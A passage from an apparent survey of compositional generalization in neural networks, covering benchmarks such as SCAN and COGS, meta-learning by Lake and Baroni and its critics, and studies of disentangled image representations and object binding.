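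Another problem was how the transformers encoded word order. The standard method gave each position its own vector, so a network trained on short answers was never trained on later positions. Csordás and colleagues encoded the distance between words instead and tested this on versions of SCAN with different length limits. With a limit of 26 actions, which includes the "around left thrice" phrases in the training set, the change raised one design's accuracy from 21% to 100%. With the original limit of 22, the same design reached only 20%. Better position encoding largely solved the length problem, but not the problem of missing combinations.

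The 81% on COGS is not evidence of progress on new structures, because 18 of the 21 types are lexical. A network that solved all of these and none of the three structural types would score 86%.

In these results, networks with very different accuracy on new combinations had almost the same in-distribution scores, so developers could not use those scores to choose between the networks. Csordás and colleagues had to use the generalization results instead, and they warn that this risks tuning a network to the test. They recommend that each benchmark include a separate set of new combinations for development.

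### Decomposition prompts and parsers

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a method that obtained almost perfect results on SCAN without training a network on it. The method uses two prompts. The first contains 8 examples of how to divide a long command into shorter ones, and the second contains 14 examples of how to translate commands into actions.

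*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) extends the approach to COGS and CFQ and illustrates it with the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first divides this into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates these in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next, so it never has to translate the whole command in one step.

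This method reached 99.7% on SCAN, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). Prompts that asked the model to write out its reasoning without dividing the command this way reached 16%. The model could evidently combine the pieces once it had them in a suitable order. But the prompt's writers had shown it how to find those pieces, which is a large part of what SCAN was meant to test. SCAN's grammar has only about 20 rules, so a few examples could cover it, which would be harder to do for ordinary English.

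Designers can also build the missing structure into a system, as they do with tensor products. A compositional parser assembles the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its phrases. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* tested two such systems on COGS, and both remained very accurate on the structural types where standard networks failed. Csordás and colleagues note that built-in structure can be too specific. Some systems with symbolic components reached 100% on SCAN, but methods inspired by SCAN brought only limited gains on other datasets.

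### Supervised training and reinforcement learning in 2026

Later networks were trained on general language before they took these tests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) tested two such models from 2024, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion. Both are far smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what those models can do.

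Fu and Liu compared two ways of training the models on each benchmark. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the correct answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, which they applied after an initial round of supervised training, the model produces eight complete answers to each training item, and training then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. One version gives a point only for an exactly correct answer, while the other gives partial credit for including the right parts and for arranging them in the right pattern.

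Besides SCAN, COGS and CFQ, they used GeoQuery, which consists of questions about geography. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right, with the three CFQ splits averaged:

| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, exact reward | Llama, partial credit | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, exact reward | Qwen, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 21.8 |
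| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 52.1 | 73.7 | 75.3 | 77.9 |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 33.8 |
| CFQ | 81.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, but mostly by a few points. CFQ scores have risen much more since 2019, from below 20% for networks trained from scratch to about 80% for both of these models with supervised training alone. The COGS scores are harder to compare with earlier ones, because Fu and Liu list a test set of 3,000 items and the original generalization set has 21,000.

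There was hardly any progress on SCAN's length split. The best recurrent network of 2018, with a single layer of 50 units, had scored 20.8%, higher than either model achieved with supervised training. After training with partial credit, Llama's errors were often small. Its answers included 98% of the required kinds of action and matched the correct pattern at 92% of positions, but only 23% were entirely correct.

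Fu and Liu argue that reinforcement learning did better because it led models to copy less from the training answers. They examined wrong answers on CFQ and GeoQuery and counted how often each three-token sequence had occurred in the training answers. Models with only supervised training used common sequences more often, even where these did not belong in the correct answer.

Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made the models better at choosing among answers they could already produce. On the SCAN length split, with one attempt per command, supervised training gave 11.0% accuracy and reinforcement learning with partial credit gave 23.9%. When Fu and Liu allowed ten attempts and counted a command as solved if any was right, the gap nearly disappeared, with supervised training at 23.8% and reinforcement learning at 24.4%. Both methods still failed on about three-quarters of the commands.

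## Can a network learn to compose by practicing on many small grammars?

In SCAN and COGS, every word keeps the same meaning throughout training, so a network can store each word's meaning in its weights, and training doesn't reward it for learning to combine newly introduced words. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) changes the training rather than the network. Its method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on thousands of tiny languages. Word meanings change from one language to the next, so the network has to infer them from examples each time.

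Each language is an episode with its own hidden grammar. A program draws four words that each stand for one color and three function words that repeat or rearrange colors. A function word takes one or two arguments, each a single word or a longer string. The program then generates 14 worked examples and 10 queries. Inputs have at most eight words, and answers have at most eight colors.

The network is an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights. It receives all the examples and one query, and must produce the right sequence of colors. Gradient descent adjusts its weights over 100,000 such episodes. In the test, the grammars are new and the weights stay fixed, so the network can learn each grammar only from the 14 examples it receives with the query.

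Lake and Baroni gave one grammar to both people and networks. Five of its examples show how it works:

| Example | Answer | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| gazzer | GREEN | the color for "gazzer" |
| dax wif | YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW | "wif" triples the color before it |
| fep zup dax | RED YELLOW RED | "zup" puts the second color between two copies of the first |
| dax kiki blicket | PINK YELLOW | "kiki" swaps its two sides |
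| blicket wif kiki fep | RED PINK PINK PINK | "kiki" applies after "wif" |

One query was "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". The left side of "kiki" gives GREEN RED GREEN and the right side gives YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW. "Kiki" swaps the two sides, so the answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW GREEN RED GREEN. None of the 14 examples contains all three function words, and "gazzer" appears in them only by itself, as "jump" does in SCAN.

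### People and networks on the same test

The 25 people in the comparison got 80.7% of the queries exactly right. The network from the best of ten training runs got 100% right when it gave its most probable answer, and the average run scored 92.9%. A transformer that Lake and Baroni trained in the usual way on just the 14 examples got no query right in any of ten runs.

Lake and Baroni also trained the network to make human-like mistakes. In a fifth of the training queries, they replaced the correct answer with a kind of error that people make, such as translating every word, even a function word, into exactly one color. When they sampled answers according to the network's probabilities, 82.4% were correct, which is close to the human figure. But this match is weak evidence of a human-like mechanism, because they had chosen the share of wrong answers in training to match people's accuracy.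 The types of error matched only loosely, with one-color-per-word translations making up 56.3% of the network's errors and 24.4% of people's.

The people and the network also had very different preparation. People learned the task in a session averaging 23 minutes, though they brought a lifetime of experience with language to it. Lake and Baroni present their network as a model of what adults can do, not of how they acquired that ability.

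### Results on SCAN and COGS

To apply the method to SCAN, Lake and Baroni built episodes from its training commands and reshuffled the meanings of some words. In one episode "jump" might mean LOOK, and in another it might mean WALK, while words such as "twice" kept their meanings. In the test all words had their original meanings, and for the "jump" split one of the ten study examples showed "jump" by itself. For COGS, they shuffled meanings within classes such as common nouns and proper names. The table compares the accuracy of the same type of transformer with and without this practice:

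| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0% | 99.9% |
| COGS, 18 lexical types | 93.9% | 99.1% |

Some of this success comes from knowledge the researchers supplied. By choosing which words to shuffle, they showed the network which words are interchangeable. Ordinary networks had failed to learn this from SCAN's three other verbs. Shuffling words did not help the meta-learned networks handle new structures, and they got every answer wrong on SCAN's length split and the three structural types of COGS.

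Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new episode resembles the practiced ones, even if its queries differ from its study examples, but that a standard network will not generalize to kinds of episodes it has not practiced. In another experiment, they studied the assumption that a new word refers to a color that has no name yet. People's answers followed this assumption 68.2% of the time, and less often when the examples contradicted it. A network that had practiced only the earlier tasks followed it 98.0% of the time and did not adjust for such counterexamples.

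*Compositional-ARC* (2025) applied the method to patterns on grids. A small network learned to combine geometric transformations in new ways and did better than the general-purpose language models of the time, though the tests used only a few transformations and grids of a fixed size.

### The case for incentives and practice

Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that several famous weaknesses of neural networks have a common cause. Training usually optimizes something other than the ability that critics later test, so the network has no incentive to acquire that ability and no opportunity to practice it.

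Their clearest example is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, much as Patel and colleagues' transformer did with "jump". Standard training measures error only on the current task, so forgetting the previous one doesn't increase the error. Irie and Lake describe episodes that present examples of one task, then examples of another, then queries about both. Forgetting the first task now increases the error, so gradient descent trains the network to remember it. They make the same argument about learning from a few examples and reasoning in several steps.

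Irie and Lake also use the argument to explain some abilities of large language models. A text may introduce a new term and soon use it in a new phrase, and textbooks write out solutions step by step. Learning to predict the next word in such texts provides practice that nobody had to design. But these models train on trillions of words, whereas children need only millions. Irie and Lake know of no successful meta-learning model trained on anything like a child's experience. They also expect a network that has practiced composition on one type of problem to fail on very different types.

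### How new were the new grammars?

A high score on new grammars could mean that the network infers rules from the examples and applies them, or it could mean that the new grammars are much like the old ones. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) checked this on the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. They compared the forms of the rules, ignoring which word names each rule. One such form is "repeat the preceding word three times".

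Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, refined the count. In 178 of the 200 validation grammars, the same three rule forms had already occurred together in a training grammar. Another 21 combined familiar forms in a new way, and one contained an unseen form. The validation set therefore mostly tests whether a network can attach new words to familiar sets of rules.

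Willkomm and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence that a network has learned to compose:

1. It scores well on test items drawn from the same source as its training data.
2. It continues to apply the demonstrated rules when an experimenter changes one property of the grammar or the query at a time.
3. Researchers can recover an explicit grammar from its internal computations and show that this grammar accounts for its answers.

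They tested the first two levels on a transformer trained by Lake and Baroni's procedure, on a recurrent network, and on three networks that Lake and Baroni had released. On the first level, their transformer got 95.2% of 2,000 validation queries right. Many of these were easy, since the validation queries closely resemble the training queries, about three-quarters of which apply at most one function word. Accuracy was 74.0% on queries whose main rule joined two arguments that could both be strings.

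On the second level, as queries grew from two words to eight, all within the trained range, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5% and the recurrent network's fell from 98.5% to 10.5%. Both still reproduced at least 99% of the study examples. The transformer's decline was steeper than a constant error rate per word would produce. Its two-word score implies that it handled each word correctly 99.2% of the time, and at that rate it would still get about 94% of eight-word queries right.

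Accuracy also depended on how a query's words were divided between the two sides of a rule. Willkomm and colleagues tested a rule that swaps its two sides, like "kiki", on seven-word queries. The transformer got 74% to 78% right when one side was a single word, but 36% to 51% when both sides were longer.

Goodale and Mascarenhas found similar gaps when they tested one of Lake and Baroni's released networks on the grammar that people had learned. They gave it 100 random queries, each with every possible assignment of colors to words. It answered 51 of them correctly under all assignments and 25 under none. In the words of the table above, one query it failed under many assignments was "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", although it had succeeded on the same query with "gazzer" in place of "dax". It answered the "dax" version correctly in 46% of cases, or 70% if another way of grouping the words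 also counts as correct. Its accuracy was 62% when "gazzer" meant green and 16% when it meant yellow, although the rules are the same for every color.

### Correct parts and an incorrect whole

Willkomm and colleagues' sharpest test uses two rules, f and g, that each join what is on their left to what is on their right. Rule g keeps the two sides in order, while f swaps them. If a and b are color words, "a g b" gives a's color followed by b's, and "a f b" gives b's color followed by a's. The study examples show each rule alone and both ways of mixing the two, and the transformer reproduced them all.

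The query was "a f b g c f d". The correct grouping depends on which rule comes first in the hidden grammar, and the network has to infer it from the examples. When f comes first, the answer is worked out as follows:

1. "b g c" keeps its order and gives b c.
2. The first f swaps a with that result, which gives b c a.
3. The last f swaps this with d, which gives d b c a.

Willkomm and colleagues also posed the inner part, steps 1 and 2, as a query of its own. For the outer part, they replaced the inner expression with words for its correct result. Across 5,000 cases, the transformer scored as follows:

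| Query | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| inner part: a f b g c | b c a | 100% |
| outer part: b c a f d | d b c a | 98.8% |
| whole: a f b g c f d | d b c a | 0% |

With the roles of f and g swapped, the transformer answered both parts correctly every time but answered the whole query correctly only 2.6% of the time.

Query length cannot explain this failure, because the transformer got every query of the form "a f b f c f d" right. The query was also unambiguous. Willkomm and colleagues enumerated all the grammars that the training program could have produced and that fit the examples, and every one gave the same answer. Training on human mistakes did not cause the failure either, since a network that Lake and Baroni had trained without imitating them also scored 0%. In about 80% of cases, the transformer answered d c b a, which would be correct if all three rules were f.

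The transformer failed only on some mixtures of three rules. On others, its accuracy ranged from 26% to 99%. It also had to answer directly, while a person could write down b c a and continue from there. The experiment therefore does not show whether the network would fail if it could answer step by step.

### New patterns and new kinds of rule

To see what the network had learned instead, Willkomm and colleagues compared two kinds of novelty. They first used rules that combine two single words into a pattern of seven colors. In training, 19 such patterns had occurred only with other types of rule, whose arguments could be strings. The transformer answered 95% of queries correctly when the pairing of rule type and pattern was new, and 96% when it was familiar.

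They then changed a property that all the training grammars shared, while demonstrating the changed rule just as often. Accuracy fell to 45% when a function word came before its single argument instead of after it, to 34% for a rule with three arguments, and to 31% for a rule that ignored its second argument and repeated the first. One of Lake and Baroni's networks reached 66% on this last rule.

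A network that inferred rules from examples should do about equally well in both conditions, because a single example is enough to show where each argument goes. The difference makes sense if the network instead substitutes new colors into a demonstrated answer, which works only when the rule has a familiar layout. Willkomm and colleagues call this recombination without rule abstraction. They connect it to coverage, the idea that a network can generalize only to inputs it can build by swapping fragments that were shown to be interchangeable in training.

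The successful half of this comparison is less impressive than it seems because answers can have at most eight colors. Seven-color rules had therefore almost always taken single words in training too, and examples of the "new" pairings looked just like familiar ones. An earlier test by Lake and Baroni is more convincing. They used 26 eight-color patterns that had not occurred in training with any type of rule, and their networks answered over 99% of the queries correctly. This shows that the networks can handle new patterns, but each query required only a demonstrated pattern with different colors, and substitution would be enough for that.

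Another failure fits the same explanation. In training, every basic word stood for exactly one color. Willkomm and colleagues gave the transformer examples that together implied that "dax" meant BLUE YELLOW, then asked it to interpret "dax" by itself. It never gave both colors. In 328 of 1,000 such episodes, it reproduced all the examples correctly but still answered with a single color.

Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the network without rules that produce four colors. It then could not reliably learn to repeat a color four times, although it had practiced with shorter and longer rules. Willkomm and colleagues also cite an experiment from *Compositional-ARC*, in which removing demonstrated two-step combinations from training reduced accuracy on three-step combinations from 87% to 21%.

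### What Lake and Baroni can reply

Lake and Baroni claimed success only for episodes like those the network had practiced, which answers many of the criticisms. It answers the one about sequences longer than eight words, where the transformer's accuracy dropped to 16.3% at nine words and below 1% at ten. It also answers those about function words in new positions, rules with three arguments and basic words with two colors. Willkomm and colleagues count their comparison of the two kinds of novelty among the findings that this reply does not cover. But all the failures in that comparison involve kinds of rule that were absent from training, where Lake and Baroni expected failure. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the network succeeds than of Lake and Baroni claiming too much.

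The decline between two and eight words is harder to excuse because these queries lie within the training support, although only 8% of training queries had six or more words. An accuracy of 95.2% counts as success on practiced episodes if success means a high average over the mixture of queries seen in training. But systematicity requires something closer to reliability on everything in the training support, and the network falls short of that.

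The reply does not explain the failure on "a f b g c f d". The sequence's length and both its rule forms were familiar, and the network could answer its parts. If the network failed because chains alternating between two rules were rare in training, then it needs practice with particular arrangements of rules, which compositional generalization was supposed to make unnecessary. Goodale and Mascarenhas's uneven results on the human test grammar are also hard to excuse this way, because Lake and Baroni had reported perfect accuracy on that grammar.

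Another possible reply is that people might fail under the new conditions too. Neither group of critics tested people on them, so the claim that the network resembles people still stands for the tasks on which Lake and Baroni compared them. But people who could solve both parts of the chain would probably solve the whole at least sometimes, since they could work it out in steps. Even if people did fail, that would not satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn, who asked for an explanation that guarantees systematicity.

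Wider practice might also solve the problem. Willkomm and colleagues doubt it, because adding the failed chain to the training data would only make one more structure familiar. But they leave open whether a broader range of grammars would remove the failure or move it elsewhere. When Goodale and Mascarenhas made rules of every length from two to eight equally common, the network did worse and struggled to generalize at all. But they changed only how often each length occurred and added no new kinds of rule. A fairer test of wider practice would train a network on many more kinds of rules and chains, withhold some chains entirely, and test it on those.

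## Do image networks recognize familiar properties in new combinations?

Researchers who render their own pictures know the value of every factor in each one, such as color or shape. They can choose which combinations a network trains on and then look for each factor in its representation. Around 2020, several groups used such pictures to test the popular hope that networks would handle new combinations if they learned disentangled representations, in which each factor has its own part. If one number stands for color and another for shape, a network could represent a blue cube it has never seen by combining its usual numbers for blue and cube.

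This works only if the encoder also separates color from shape in combinations outside the training support, which training does not guarantee.

### How a variational autoencoder separates factors

Much of this work used variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn from unlabeled pictures. The encoder produces a short list of numbers, often ten, from which a decoder tries to redraw the picture. For each number, the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random value from the resulting bell curve. Training minimizes

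reconstruction error + β × sum of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

where the sum runs over all the numbers in the list. The second term is zero for a number that always has μ = 0 and σ = 1, because such a number carries no information about the picture. Any information therefore has a cost, and the formula charges for each number separately. This tends to make the network use few numbers and give each of them a single factor. A standard VAE sets β to 1, while a β-VAE uses a larger value to strengthen the effect. Another variant, FactorVAE, adds a penalty for statistical dependence among the numbers.

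### Squares on the right-hand side

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested whether more disentangled VAEs were better at redrawing unseen combinations. One of their datasets, dSprites, shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, with varying size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. They withheld pictures from training in three ways:

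| Withheld pictures | Result |
|---|---|
| ellipses in one corner, within one range of sizes and one range of rotations | all networks succeeded |
| squares anywhere in the right half | all networks failed |
| all shapes in the right half | all networks failed |

The first condition removes one cell from a grid of 3^5 = 243. Training still includes ellipses in the same corner at other sizes and rotations, so a network can succeed by relying on similar pictures. The second condition is the real test of recombination. It removes about a sixth of the pictures, but training still includes squares on the left and the other shapes on both sides. The third condition tests extrapolation, because it uses positions that never appear in training. The results were similar for 3D Shapes, a dataset of rooms that each contain one colored object.

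The researchers measured disentanglement by predicting each factor from the numbers in the representation. The score is 1 if each number helps predict only one factor, and 0 if each is equally useful for all of them. Networks with higher scores were no more likely to succeed, but they failed differently. When a square belonged on the right, less disentangled networks tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

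Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder without an encoder, giving it the true value of every factor. This input was perfectly disentangled, yet the decoder still could not draw a square on the right.

### Encoder or decoder?

Recognizing a picture does not require drawing it, so an encoder might still be useful when the decoder fails. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) therefore examined where encoders placed unseen combinations. This required highly disentangled networks, which represent each factor with a separate number. Unlabeled pictures alone do not reliably produce such networks, because infinitely many mixtures of the factors would describe the pictures equally well. The researchers instead gave their networks two pictures and an instruction such as "shape", and the networks had to redraw the first picture with the shape from the second. Changing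 one factor at a time favors keeping the factors separate, and many of the networks scored above 0.95 for disentanglement.

The encoders still misplaced the unseen combinations, shifting their representations of squares on the right toward those of combinations that had occurred in training. Even models with high disentanglement scores reconstructed the withheld squares poorly. One VAE with a score of 1.00 had a reconstruction error of 7.5 on training pictures and 367 on the withheld squares. Another, with a score of 0.88, had errors of 8.4 and 183.

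Two further experiments ruled out the decoder as the only cause. In the first, the researchers removed the decoder and trained encoders to output the labeled value of each factor, but the same errors appeared. In the second, they trained a decoder on all of dSprites, including squares on the right, then froze it and trained a new encoder with it, leaving out those squares. The decoder could draw every combination, but it still drew most of the withheld squares incorrectly because the encoder misplaced them.

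*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tested whether classifiers could identify both shape and size from a β-VAE's representation of unseen shape–size pairs. On a scale where random guessing scores 0, they scored 0% on dSprites and 15% on 3D Shapes. Every model in the comparison classified accurately on a random test split, so the new combinations caused the failure.

### Factors that share pixels

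All the failures in *Lost in Latent Space* up to this point involved shape. Whether a pixel in dSprites is white depends on shape and position together, so a network must learn how the two interact. In 3D Shapes, by contrast, the floor and the walls occupy different pixels, so a network can read each color from its own region without learning how the colors combine.

Montero and colleagues predicted that networks would succeed when the withheld factors did not share pixels. They tested this on 3D Shapes and on MPI3D, a dataset of objects attached to a robot arm. The table gives results for Wasserstein autoencoders, which are similar to VAEs but apply their penalty to the representations of all pictures together rather than to each one. The errors are comparable only within a dataset:

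| Dataset | Withheld combinations | Disentanglement | Error on training pictures | Error on withheld pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | pill-shaped objects in blue or purple | 1.00 | 5.9 | 214.4 |
| 3D Shapes | some floor colors with some wall colors | 0.97 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| MPI3D | cylinders at half of the arm's angles | 0.98 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| MPI3D | cylinders and spheres on a salmon background | 0.97 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

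The disentanglement scores are almost the same, so they could not have predicted which tests a network would fail. The amount of missing data does not explain the difference either, because on MPI3D the easier background test withheld more of the pictures (about a sixth) than the harder angle test (about an eighth).

The distinction may not cover every case. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) found that disentangled models could encode and redraw unseen pairings of object size and camera angle in 3D Shapes, although both factors affect how the object looks. This may be because size and angle change gradually, which lets a network interpolate between similar pictures, whereas interpolating between a square and an ellipse is harder.

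### Seventeen methods on four datasets

These experiments mostly used autoencoders. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the problem was more general by comparing 17 methods across more than 2,000 trained models. Each model had to predict the value of every factor in a picture. The pictures came from dSprites, 3D Shapes, MPI3D photographs, and CelebGlow, a new dataset of generated faces that vary in smile, age and hair color.

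Besides a random split, they divided the data in three ways, each time using only about 30% of it for training:

- **Composition** withholds combinations of familiar values.
- **Interpolation** withholds values at intervals within a factor's range, such as medium-sized hearts when small and large ones are in training.
- **Extrapolation** withholds values at the upper end of the range.

They scored the answers with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average. It can also be negative. The table shows the scores of an ordinary convolutional network, which looks for small patterns across the whole picture, multiplied by 100:

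| Dataset | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 100.0 | 53.3 | 99.7 | 78.4 |
| 3D Shapes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 48.9 |
| CelebGlow | 95.4 | 75.9 | 86.9 | 57.9 |
| MPI3D | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |

The dSprites scores come from a version limited to rotations below 90 degrees, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. Even on this version, new combinations of familiar values were harder for the network than entirely new values. On MPI3D, none of the 17 methods scored above 49 for composition.

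On 3D Shapes, all but one method scored above 93 for composition. Schott and colleagues suggest this is because the floor, walls and object are mostly in the same places in every picture, so a model can read their colors from fixed spots. In MPI3D, a model first has to find the tip of the arm. Computer-generated versions of the MPI3D pictures gave similar results, so photographic detail was not the main difficulty.

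Some of the contrast between the datasets may also come from a difference in how hard their splits were. In 3D Shapes, the composition split involved three colors and the camera angle. Training included every picture in which at least one of these four factors had its first value, so any three of the four values in a test picture had appeared together in training. The MPI3D split involved only the arm's two angles, each with 40 settings. Training included pictures in which at least one angle was at one of its first six settings, so the pairs of angles in the test pictures had never appeared in training.

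### Errors toward the middle

When a value lay outside the training range, the models tended to predict one inside it. Schott and colleagues measured this with the ratio

distance from prediction to average ÷ distance from true value to average.

Suppose training includes horizontal positions from 0 to 24, with an average of 12. If the true position is 30 and the model predicts 21, the prediction is 9 from the average and the true position is 18 from it, so the ratio is 9 ÷ 18 = 0.5. Most ratios were between 0 and 1, so most predictions fell between the training average and the true value. Different architectures made similar errors, so averaging their answers would not have corrected them.

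When a single factor had an unseen value, the models usually predicted the other factors almost as well as on a random split, though less consistently. For example, a model might get an object's size wrong but its position right. This counts against the view that neural networks mix all the factors together, but it is not evidence of compositional generalization, because the test pictures contained an unseen value.

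Schott and colleagues also tested whether the readout caused the failures. They trained it to output the true factor values when given those values as input, and it scored at least 0.99 on every split. A simple readout can therefore handle new combinations if the encoder still represents the factors separately, which the trained encoders did not do reliably.

### What each inductive bias contributed

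The 17 methods tested three sources of inductive bias: the format of the representation, the architecture and pretraining. Some of their scores show how uneven the benefits were:

| Method | dSprites, composition | MPI3D, composition | MPI3D, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 4.3 | −6.2 | −9.9 |
| PCL | 45.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 |
| ordinary convolutional network | 53.3 | 34.7 | 18.3 |
| the same type with pixel coordinates | 99.1 | 27.7 | 15.3 |
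| large rotation-equivariant network | 26.0 | 45.9 | 10.5 |
| DenseNet | 97.6 | 44.0 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.0 | 26.3 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 55.8 | 23.8 | 54.1 |

β-VAE and PCL both aim to represent each factor with a separate number. PCL learns from pairs of pictures that differ in only a few factors, which gives it more information than a β-VAE. Both still did worse than the ordinary convolutional network. The comparison is not entirely fair, because that network trained on the labels from the start, while the β-VAE and PCL encoders used none.

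Architecture made a large difference, but no design was best on every dataset. Adding each pixel's coordinates to the input almost solved the composition test on dSprites but lowered the score on MPI3D. The rotation-equivariant network, whose internal features rotate along with the picture, did the reverse.

Pretraining on a large collection of photographs improved ResNet-50's extrapolation on MPI3D but not its composition, and it made composition worse on dSprites. Pretraining improved the larger ResNet-101 on both composition tests, so the effect depended on the network as well as the data.

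### Does the degree of disentanglement matter?

Studies disagree about whether disentanglement correlates with accuracy. Schott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63, although it varied by dataset and split. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports no correlation when the encoder itself receives unfamiliar pictures. Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. Schott and colleagues included test pictures when they measured disentanglement, so a high score partly reflected how well the encoder separated the factors in those same pictures.

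Results on more natural images are more encouraging. CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions. Those with more disentangled representations were better at recognizing unusual pairs of attributes and objects, according to a 2024 study by Abbasi and colleagues, cited by Uselis and colleagues. This is only a correlation, but *FlowComposer* (2026) tested the effect of removing the component of its model that separates attributes from objects, while keeping the rest of the training the same. Accuracy on attribute–object pairs fell on every dataset. Even with this component, the part of the representation meant for attributes still revealed a lot about the object, and vice versa.

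Partial separation can therefore help, but a high disentanglement score on familiar pictures does not show that an encoder will separate the factors in new ones. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, described the compositional abilities of disentangled models as "extremely limited" and turned to networks that represent each object separately. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still called the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalization unclear.

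### A cheaper test for more than 5,000 models

A thorough test should withhold combinations of every pair of factors. With six factors, training a separate network for each pair would take 15 training runs. Camposampiero and colleagues found a way to test all the pairs in a single run.

Suppose the factors are shape, color and size. The experimenter chooses some values of each, such as cone, yellow and large, and withholds from training every picture with at least two chosen values. Training still includes cones, yellow objects and large objects, but no yellow cones, large cones or large yellow objects. For an easier test, the experimenter withholds only pictures with chosen values for all three factors.

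A network can pass the easier test without separating the factors. It might store "large cone" as a single feature and still recognize a large yellow cone if training included large cones in other colors. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, most networks scored close to 100% on the easier tests but struggled on the harder ones. The near-perfect composition scores that Schott and colleagues found on 3D Shapes came from the easier kind of test.

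The single-run method gave scores 11.6% lower on average than separate tests of each pair, partly because it withholds more data. Both methods showed the same overall pattern. Pretrained networks generally did worse than those trained from scratch, and training for up to 240 times as many steps did not solve the problem. These networks had labels for every relevant factor, so missing information cannot explain their failures.

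### Attribute Invariant Networks

Giving each factor its own network produced the best results in this evaluation. An error in naming the color then cannot change the weights that recognize shape. But the system grows with every factor, and in the tests, using separate networks increased the number of weights by 300% to 600%.

Camposampiero and colleagues designed Attribute Invariant Networks to keep most of this benefit at a lower cost. Each factor has its own small encoder at the start and its own readout at the end. The large middle part is shared, but it processes the output of each encoder separately:

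1. The shape encoder extracts features from the picture.
2. The shared part processes these features by themselves.
3. The shape readout names the shape.

The color encoder and readout use the same middle part in a separate pass. An error in naming the color can change the color encoder and the shared part, but not the shape encoder. In the experiments, the separate encoders consisted of only the first layer of ResNet-18, a standard image network. This increased the number of weights by between 6.4% and 16%, down from a maximum of 600%.

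The new design improved accuracy on unseen combinations by an average of 23.43 percentage points over the ordinary ResNet-18. The table shows four of the six datasets. CLEVR contains rendered solids, I-RAVEN contains simple shapes from visual puzzles, and Cars3D contains rendered cars. An answer counts as correct only if every factor is right:

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
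|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

Sharing the middle part did not lower the score on CLEVR but lowered it by almost 17 points on MPI3D. Even completely separate networks got at least one factor wrong in nearly half of the unseen combinations on CLEVR.

One reason is that both designs control which errors can change which weights, but not what each encoder responds to. If most cones in the training data are large, the shape encoder can still learn to use size as a clue to shape. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither design guarantees independence between factors. Both also require the designer to know the relevant factors in advance and label them in the training pictures, which is much harder for photographs of everyday scenes than for rendered shapes.

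## Does dividing a scene into objects help?

Most of the pictures in these experiments contained a single object. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere adds the binding problem, which is keeping track of which color belongs to which shape. Even if a network represents color and shape separately, its list of the properties present would be the same for a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* that difficulty with binding is the underlying reason neural networks fail to generalize as people do.

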